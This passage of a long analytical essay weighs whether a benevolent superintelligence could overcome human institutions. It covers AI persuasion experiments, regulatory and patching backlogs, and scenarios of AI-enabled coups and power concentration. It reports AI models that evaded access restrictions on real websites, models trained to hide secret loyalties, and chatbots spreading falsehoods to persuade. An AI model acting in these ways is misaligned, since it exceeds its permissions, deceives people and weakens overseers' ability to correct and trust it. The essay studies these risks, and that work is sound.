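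However, nobody in these groups had to give anything up. Agreeing on a paragraph about the voting age is much easier than agreeing on who pays for a power line, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI could arrange the kind of compensation that contested reforms often need. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a further objection, made by Volpe, that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with free deliberation, in which people may reasonably continue to disagree.

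People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Those who do join still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This could save a lot of time, but people might stay just as divided because they would not have heard each other's reasons.

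### From survey participants to veto holders

No one took part in these experiments as a minister, judge or regulator. Such officials might in some ways be easier to persuade than the public, because an AI adviser needs to reach only a few of them and listening to advice is part of their job. In the debater experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a statement supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders.

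Suppose a project needs the support of three officials who all oppose it, and an AI has an independent 48% chance of persuading each one. The AI would win over all three about 11% of the time. A human persuader with a 30% chance for each would succeed about 3% of the time. The AI would be about four times as likely to succeed, but it would still usually fail unless it could keep coming back with new arguments.

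Even these figures are probably too favourable. The participants had little at stake, whereas an official who expects a reform to reduce their power may believe every argument for it and still say no. Officials would also have advisers, lawyers and perhaps their own AI to point out weaknesses in the case.

Opponents can use the same tools to persuade the public. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in three countries that moved voters towards the candidate they liked less. Before the 2024 American election, chatbots arguing for Donald Trump moved supporters of Kamala Harris towards him, and chatbots arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her. If both sides have equally capable AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. As with AI lawyers, that would tend to favour whoever wants to block a reform. Hackenburg and colleagues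 point out that influence could also pass to the companies that build the AI, since they can decide which positions it argues for.

### What honesty costs

The experiments link persuasion to inaccuracy, but they don't quite show that a benevolent AI would have to give up much of its influence to stay accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The false claims in their other experiments may have been a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

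In the most persuasive settings, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven were inaccurate. On average, each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in agreement. A rough calculation therefore suggests that removing the inaccurate claims would reduce the persuasive effect by about two points out of 15.9. This assumes that the 0.3-point relationship is causal, which is uncertain, and that the AI couldn't find true claims to replace the false ones.

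Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of honesty more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. The difference between 12.9 and 11.0 was small enough to be chance.

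Since almost all the theories were false, honesty barely reduced the AI's persuasiveness when it argued for the truth. This suggests that honesty would not much hinder an AI trying to convince parents that a safe vaccine is safe. An honest AI would probably lose more influence where the evidence is uncertain. For instance, it might have to admit that nobody knows a gene drive's long-term effects, while its opponents confidently predict disaster.

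People don't reliably reward honesty. In the debater experiments, they were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. In the conspiracy experiments, they rated the AI that promoted a theory as more informative than the one that refuted it. But after an AI told them in a second conversation that the first had misled them, and rebutted its false claims, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. An honest AI might therefore undo much of a dishonest AI's influence if it could speak to people afterward and they believed its account of who had lied.

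True statements can still mislead people. Some of the remaining 4.6-point rise came from arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Good intentions don't guarantee accuracy either. According to Nature Asia (2025), the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because of imbalances in their knowledge.

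Other kinds of restraint may reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than honesty does. In the petition experiments, an AI that mainly gave information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. An AI that could also use techniques such as stirring emotion or getting people to agree to small steps first raised signing by 23.7 points. In the debater experiments, slowing the AI to human speed reduced its effect by about four points out of 14. An AI that wanted people to have time to think of objections might give up both the techniques and the speed, although neither requires lying.

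### If nobody could refuse

Today's models are far from irresistible, as more than half of the opponents in the debater experiments did not change sides. Increasing model size alone would not make them irresistible soon, because at 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, another 30 points would take almost 19 such increases. But better training has already brought larger gains than size, and a superintelligence might find methods that can't be predicted from this trend.

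An AI that could persuade anyone would remove one of the main obstacles to doing good, but people's agreement would no longer be evidence that a decision was right. Suppose that 90% of parents agree to a treatment when it suits their child and 20% agree when it doesn't. A parent's agreement is then useful evidence that the treatment is right, and her refusal is a useful warning. If an AI could get every parent to agree in both cases, both signals would be lost, as they were when Tanzania forced farmers into villages. A parent's consent would also no longer make the decision her own.

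The conspiracy experiments show a weak version of this problem. An AI that was free to lie could move people about as far towards a false belief as away from it, so their agreement was poor evidence that it was right. An honesty rule helped considerably, but an honest AI could still persuade people of claims it mistakenly believed.

A benevolent AI that became this persuasive would have reason to hold back. It could present the strongest case against its own proposal, or encourage people to consult an AI that it did not control. It could also leave several months between the conversation and the decision. In the follow-up to the debater experiments, about 85% of the AI's effect had faded after that long. Many of the people the AI had persuaded would stop agreeing, and reforms would take longer, but those who still agreed would have had time to hear the other side.

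## What happens when today's AI meets institutions

Today's AI systems find drug candidates, software flaws and mathematical proofs faster than people can approve the drugs, fix the flaws and absorb the proofs. These cases show where backlogs form. But because none of these systems is superintelligent, the cases can't show whether the backlogs would last once an AI could also do the work of clearing them.

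### A drug that waited longer than it took to find

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. According to AJMC, a medical news service, finding the drug took 18 months, and the company finished its first safety tests in people a year later. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it now takes 12 to 18 months on average to find a drug, compared with the traditional two and a half to four years.

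A 12-week trial in 71 patients followed. The 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The biotechnology news site GEN reported that Insilico had these results by late 2024 and was planning a larger trial. The first patient in that trial took a dose in September 2026, about 21 months later. Insilico presumably spent some of that time dealing with regulators, and some raising money, making the drug and signing up hospitals.

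The new trial, a Phase 3 study of 320 patients, is the last stage before an application for approval. Its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, mostly for biological reasons. The disease progresses slowly, and a drug that helps for 12 weeks may not help for a year. China's drug regulator, which would probably decide first, aims to review a standard application within 200 working days, or roughly ten months. That leaves 14 to 26 months to recruit patients, analyse the data and prepare the application.

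Official review would therefore take about a quarter of the remaining wait. Recruitment is harder to classify. The disease is uncommon, and each patient has to agree that she may take a placebo for a year. An AI that searched hospital records could find suitable patients sooner, if the hospitals allowed it.

The drug may also not work, since 18 patients are far too few to be sure. In that case the wait would have protected people from a useless treatment. There is also little sign yet of the regulatory backlog that Amodei predicts. Insilico has named 31 drug candidates, of which 13 have clearance for human trials and one has reached Phase 3. Most of the others are still at stages where progress depends at least as much on science and money as on officials.

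### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The queue is much clearer in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also uses its models to scan *open-source software*, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check some of the findings before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, who decide what to fix.

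Anthropic publishes running totals. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a copy of its dashboard that Openwall (2026) posted at the time. The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

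The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those five months, Anthropic reported around 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched around 100. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some will be false alarms.

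The security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this count is lower because it includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed", whereas 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. By either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so both have a commercial interest in how the numbers look.

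People slow the process at two points, checking and repair. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

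Part of this burden comes from the AI's own errors. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Poireault. More accurate AI would shorten this part of the queue without any change in the institution. KIberblick says that its own small project, which checks each finding before reporting it, has had 80% of 120 flaws fixed. That result is self-reported, but it fits the idea that sending fewer, better reports gets more flaws fixed.

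AI might also write the patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program behaved. Newer models have since overtaken both, and progress seems quick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and drafted patches for them. But a drafted patch protects users only after a maintainer accepts it and they install it.

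The queue was much shorter where the software's owners had both staff and authority. Volunteers who receive reports from a stranger can't work as fast. Anthropic reported in May that companies using another Claude tool on their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

Hardly anyone opposes fixing security flaws, so the constraints here are human but not very political. The maintainers lack time, which money or better AI could give them. A superintelligence would probably clear most of this queue without breaking the law. It would have a harder time with the Philippine lawsuit over Golden Rice, where the other side does not want the product at all.

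### Proofs that their authors cannot explain

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. In 2026 its committee concluded that AI had made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and changed the rules for the 2027 conference. The new rules allow each author at most five papers and require each paper to have a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains it.

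The cap limits how many papers each author can submit, but not the total, and submissions still grew. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and STOC lists 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, instead of eight. Submissions grew even faster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where they tripled in a year to 60,000.

Under the STOC instructions for the videos, a reviewer may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, so a correct and important proof could be rejected. The committee wants the conference to help researchers learn from each other as well as to collect true theorems, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions does little to help others learn. Although software can check a proof in minutes, people still need time to understand it, but a superintelligence might be a very good teacher.

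Rejection by STOC also does much less harm than rejection by a drug regulator, because the author can put the proof online the same day and anyone may use it. The committee controls recognition and a place on the programme, so its queue slows careers more than it slows mathematics.

Two conferences adapted to AI within a single annual cycle. STOC gave up anonymous submission and made all papers public, partly so that reviewers could use AI on them without breaching confidentiality. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, tied the right to submit to the supply of reviewers. From 2027, a researcher may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. A committee that can vote to change its own rules can adapt more easily than an agency that needs a new law, but these cases suggest that some institutions will respond to AI within months.

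### A billion users and a quarter of businesses

More than a billion people use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT, while countries in Comin and Hobijn's data took an average of 45 years just to begin using a new technology. AI's rapid spread is the best present-day evidence against the idea that people are slow to accept new things. But people can use a chatbot on a phone or computer they already own without anyone else's agreement, so its adoption faces almost no veto points.

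Organisations have been slower. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60% do in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit from AI, the same share as before.

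The effect on national productivity is hard to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the average since the Second World War. But ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a useful gain. If the 16% who use AI daily had become 10% more productive over three years, and nobody else had gained anything, annual growth would have risen by only about half a percentage point.

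These figures are weak evidence of political obstacles because the surveys do not separate legal barriers from cost, habit or a lack of suitable work. A roofing company that doesn't use AI may have no use for it. Computing firms and roofers are subject to the same Congress, so the gap between industries probably reflects the kind of work more than national politics. Some of the gap may still come from rules that differ between industries, since a hospital needs approvals that a publisher doesn't.

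### A minister without a portfolio

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. It was to judge every bid for a government contract objectively and make tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Diella had launched that January as a chatbot that helped citizens use online government services.

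Three months after the announcement, prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest. Anliker wrote in a Swiss newspaper that prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged public tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) adds that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of taking kickbacks. These are accusations against the officials, not the software.

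As of August 2026, Diella had not yet started work on tenders. Rama had said that it would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids, according to IntelliNews. The Albanian IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that the system had begun making decisions on its own. So far Diella seems to have served as a spokesperson. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reported that in November it presented a reform of government purchasing in a video message.

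Albania has not really tried using AI to reduce corruption, so this case is not evidence that AI fails to do so. Calling an AI a minister gave it no power over contracts, since people still decided what it could see and do. If the prosecutors are right, some of those people were profiting from the practices it was meant to end. A far more intelligent system in the same position might have noticed the rigged tenders, but it would have needed access to the bids and someone outside the agency to report to.

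Ordinary office tools have also met obstacles in government, though more mundane ones. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of the tool in the same period and did not find good evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Today's tools are far better, but a memo that takes ten minutes to write instead of an hour may still wait a week to be discussed at a meeting.

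### Data centres and the price of going slower

AI companies need planning permission to build data centres, and many towns have refused it. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of data centre projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in the following three months. Residents mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise. These totals probably overstate the effect of protest, because a delayed project may have had other problems and most delayed projects have not been cancelled.

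In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre project, after residents objected to how much water it would use. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and continued under the rules of the surrounding county. This is a very small-scale example of Shulman's regulatory haven. The opposition improved the design but did not stop the project.

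Local resistance has so far slowed individual sites more than AI as a whole. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the past decade. National restrictions could change this, because they would be much harder to avoid than a city council's vote. In November 2026 Reuters reported investors' worries that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

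In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of Americans surveyed wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is consistent with the wide use of chatbots, since a person can enjoy one and still want its maker to follow rules.

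But the question didn't specify what people would lose by waiting. "More slowly" might mean that a better chatbot arrives next year, or that a cure for a parent's lung disease arrives after the parent has died. People might answer differently in the second case, and patients with fibrosis would probably answer differently from everyone else. The survey is fairly good evidence that the public wants safeguards, but we can't learn much from it about how much people would give up for them.

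If the preference is real, some human constraints exist because people want them. A benevolent AI could tell voters what they lose with each month of delay and let them reconsider, but it should not treat their answer as a mistake merely because the AI would have chosen differently.

### When a model does not stop

A law-abiding agent has to stop when it lacks permission, but today's models don't always do so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

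Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It was judging its own product, and a list of cases does not show how often a model behaves this way. Still, a company has little reason to invent such cases, so the behaviour almost certainly occurs.

Most likely, the model was trying to finish its task and treated the restriction as another technical problem. If so, that may be more worrying than malice for the question of benevolent AI. Even if a benevolent AI is defined as one that respects the law, an actual system trained to get results may not reliably distinguish the lawful workarounds that Amodei hopes for from ways to evade a rule. The more capable the system is, the more rules it will be able to evade.

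The workarounds also made the AI less useful, because Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A health ministry that caught an AI evading its import rules would probably react similarly, and the next vaccine shipment would wait longer at the border even if its papers were in order.

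## Scenarios and forecasts of concentrated power

When Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, Anthropic could respond by cutting off its internet access. Nobody could do that to an AI strong enough to override governments. Some researchers therefore consider such an AI dangerous even if it means well. It might be wrong about what is good for people, and nobody could make it stop. Even if it was never wrong, anyone who gained control of it would gain its power over everyone else.

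Most of the detailed scenarios describe humans using AI to take control. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. In a forum post about their report, Davidson and colleagues compare this with the more familiar fear that AI will take over by itself. In both cases a superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for the people who control it. An AI that overrode a government for everyone's good would also be seizing power, though with a better motive.

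### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, carry them out slowly or talk to journalists. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and a third official carried out the order. Their refusal helped turn Congress and the public against Nixon, who resigned ten months later.

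AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, removing a check on the ruler's power. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI, each working around the clock. A coup without human supporters would also require robots to do the physical work, such as fighting.

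Suppose a coup needs ten army commanders, and each has an independent 70% chance of obeying. All ten will obey less than 3% of the time. If copies of a single AI with the same 70% chance replace the commanders, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that they all obey rises to about 70%. But if that AI had only a 1% chance of obeying, the coup would be less likely to succeed than with human commanders. Replacing officers with AI could therefore protect a country better if the AI reliably refused illegal orders, but would remove the protection officers provide if it always obeyed the president.

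### Loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make coups easier. The most visible is that leaders openly demand loyal AI. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because it fears falling behind a rival power. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. The robots will therefore follow some illegal orders, although nobody designed them for a coup. Settling the priority would be hard in any case, because the president and the courts may disagree in a constitutional crisis about what the law requires, and someone could give the AI false information about what is happening.

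AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive whose AI researchers obeyed only him could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until ministries and armies were using the models. Researchers have already made AI models that hide their aims, but the deception is basic and takes a lot of technical work, so a company's staff would probably notice an attempt today. Outsiders need good access to a model to find a hidden aim. In one experiment, teams that could examine a model's training data found the aim researchers had hidden, but a team that could only question the model did not.

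The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Once AI does all the work of improving AI, a small lead could grow very fast. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, in the first four months. A company with a four-month lead might then have AI that no rival could match. It would have good reasons not to release a model that could design weapons, but its leaders might still demand unrestricted access for themselves. They could use the model to develop weapons secretly or hack the army's existing robots. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

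The report combines all three dangers in a fictional story. Nathan Reeves runs the US government's only AI project and fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He may sincerely believe that he is preventing a war. A benevolent AI that dropped its limits on coercion might also seize power to prevent a war, and citizens would find it just as hard to remove.

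This story requires AI far beyond today's, armies that depend on autonomous weapons, and tests that all fail to detect the secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would want to seize power, but they suspect that many would start with more modest aims and seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, even a safeguard that a determined plotter could remove would help, because it would stop people who had never planned a coup from drifting into one.

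### Safeguards that add veto points

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each danger and acknowledge problems with most of them:

| Danger | Main safeguards | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Train AI to obey the law, and divide control of military AI among several officials | In a crisis, leaders may rush AI into use without these limits |
| AI secretly loyal to someone | Let independent auditors examine models and training data, and buy military AI from several suppliers | The suppliers may all have used one company's AI to build their systems |
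| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Share it with auditors, legislators and other parts of government | Sharing also spreads dangerous abilities |

Several of these measures deliberately add veto points. For instance, some orders to military AI might need approval from several senior officials, and judges might be able to veto them. Such rules can make AI less productive, which gives a leader an excuse to remove them. The report nevertheless claims that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them begins at once. That seems optimistic for secret loyalties, because auditors might have to detect them in an AI more capable than any of their tools.

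### A 23% chance of control by a few

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If there is only a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the overall probability is about 12%, plus the chance that power becomes this concentrated even though at least one assumption fails.

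The number is largely a personal judgement. Nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Dividing a forecast into steps can expose assumptions, but the result is still very sensitive to them. If a route to power requires four things to happen, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has a 13% chance. At 75% each, it has a 32% chance, and nobody has enough experience of such events to know which is closer.

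Another LessWrong post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a probability of more than 50% that present trends lead to stable autocracy by default. It relies partly on a simulation in which the chance to prevent this ends around 2027, and its author expects to be wrong in specific ways. The two forecasts cover different outcomes, since more than 25 people might share power in an autocracy, but the gap between them also suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the forecaster.

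Nonplus's comparison of the routes may be more useful than the total. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by AI company bosses add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

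This forecast counts on a human constraint to keep companies in check, but a government may be able to stop a company and still not do so. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. This is weak evidence about how a president would respond to a coup, which would threaten him directly and give him a much stronger reason to act. But without independent reports, he might learn of the danger too late. A president friendly with a company might also become its partner, which is one of the two routes that nonplus considers most likely.

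### Companies, presidents and unused powers

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects governments to need AI more and more to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, so a government that distrusted one could turn to another. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous. People might then have to rely on the leading company's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI. The company could overpower its government by selling the army an AI that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, or by keeping its AI to itself and using it to develop weapons.

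Cotra suggests two rules, with an outside body to check that companies follow them. Companies would have to let anyone buy any model they use internally and train models to obey the law instead of the company. The sales rule would make exclusive access much harder, but it could also put a model that is good at hacking on the market as soon as the company's staff began using it. Keeping several companies equally advanced would also spread power, but Cotra warns that a closer race leaves less time for safety work.

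A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies, with the executive branch deciding what the AI should aim for. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively supports a government-led project if the first project to build human-level AI might grow into a world government, because company boards were not designed or tested to control political power. Davidson and colleagues, in another report published by Forethought, advise against a single central project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If nonplus is right that most of the danger involves heads of government, a government-led project would need strong limits on the leader in charge of it.

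AI might greatly increase a president's power even without robot soldiers. In an October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. He looks back to the historian Arthur Schlesinger's 1973 book on the "imperial presidency". Davidson and colleagues similarly point out that governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers.

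Suppose an agency could lawfully prosecute 100,000 minor offences a year but has enough lawyers for only 1,000. With unlimited AI lawyers, it could search the records of every opponent of the president and prosecute every offence it found, without a new law from Congress. This seems easier than a military coup because it needs less advanced AI and no obviously illegal order. Shulman hopes the same kind of cheap legal work will help people get permits. Courts could still throw out selective prosecutions, but they would have to notice the pattern and keep up with the volume.

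A few companies already dominate AI hardware. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Economic power is spread much more widely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns even 1%. A company with most of the world's AI chips would still depend on other people for electricity, factories and food, unless its AI could replace those people.

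### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed people to take part. A government needs taxpayers, for example, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do most of what people do, and do it better or more cheaply, this reason to serve people weakens.

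Competition would then speed up the process, because companies that insisted on human managers would lose business to those that didn't. The winners could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which would bring them more profit. Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but a state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

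Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because their governments can also raise money without taxing citizens much. Davidson and colleagues note that such governments tend to become less accountable. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, probably because it already had strong institutions. This suggests that countries could reduce the danger by securing citizens' rights before the AI revenue arrives. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Norway still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers.

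Elections could continue throughout this process. Rose Hadshar, who also worked on the report about coups, told 80,000 Hours that people who were getting richer might happily vote for whoever offered them the most, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment and shaped what voters believed. She doubts that checks and balances, which developed to work at human speed, would automatically work at AI speed.

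People might give up control deliberately. In *AI: 'Handoverism'*, Parekh (2026) opposes the view that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI gently and by choice. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Meta's Alexandr Wang and Amodei all want humans to keep authority, but disagree about whether people could surrender it or find themselves unable to use it. In these cases, people would stop applying the constraints that an AI would otherwise have to overcome.

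AI could also strengthen people's influence. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their past statements. Few voters now have the time or expertise to do this. The same technology could support surveillance like that in George Orwell's *1984*, Page's bad scenario, so the outcome depends heavily on who controls the agents.

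*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who predicts one must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why people fail to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues offer such an explanation, arguing that each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist. But their argument is about incentives, and it does not establish how fast the process would go or how much influence people would lose before they reacted.

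### The case for concentrated control

The 2026 essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes the unpopular argument that control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) by one person or a small group may be the least bad practical option. It argues that wide access would give millions of people AI that could improve itself and invent new weapons. One vicious person might then do enormous damage, since defenders could not prepare for every possible attack. Preventing this would require watching everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the kind of power that wide access was supposed to avoid.

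The essay also argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would probably treat people well. In its account, most of the suffering under past rulers came from fear, greed and bad information. Kings who lost their thrones could also lose their lives, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled output for years. A ruler with superintelligence would be safe, could get accurate information by asking, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.

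According to the essay, most people are at least mildly kind and would become kinder over decades of complete security. It gives a 90 to 99% probability of a good or very good outcome and a 1 to 10% probability of a very bad one. Like nonplus's forecast, these estimates are personal judgements, and the essay calls its uncertainty large.

The essay is right that past tyrants are imperfect evidence about a ruler who has nothing to fear. But nobody has watched such a ruler become kinder either, and the essay acknowledges that the psychological evidence is indirect. The statistics on autocrats give some support to its claim that the choice of ruler matters a great deal, but little reason to expect the choice to turn out well. The essay accepts that the contest for power favours worse people, but predicts that time and security will improve most of them.

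One participant in the companion debate on LessWrong doubts that this improvement would happen. A ruler could ask his AI to help him become wiser, but most people would not think to ask. Suppose he has a one in 10,000 chance of asking each day. If that chance stays constant, he is 97% likely to ask within a century. But if he grows comfortable and the chance halves after each year, he has only about a 7% chance of ever asking. The hopeful forecast therefore depends on how the ruler's curiosity changes over a very long time, which nobody knows.

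There are also options besides wide access and control by one ruler. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the most general abilities with the public if that is safe, and otherwise with staff, auditors and several branches of government. They would use AI's hacking skills to strengthen important systems before releasing those skills widely, much as Anthropic tries to do through Project Glasswing. The essay itself says that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler, and that it would be much better if the public directed the group. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on whether those in charge are accountable and whether others can contest their decisions.

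### Telling a good plan from a bad one

A slow civil service will delay a vaccination campaign as well as a coup. Soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd can also refuse to protect health workers in a district they dislike. If people knew which plans were good, they could remove only the obstacles to those plans. But someone plotting to seize power has every reason to pose as a reformer, and a superintelligence would be very good at helping them do it.

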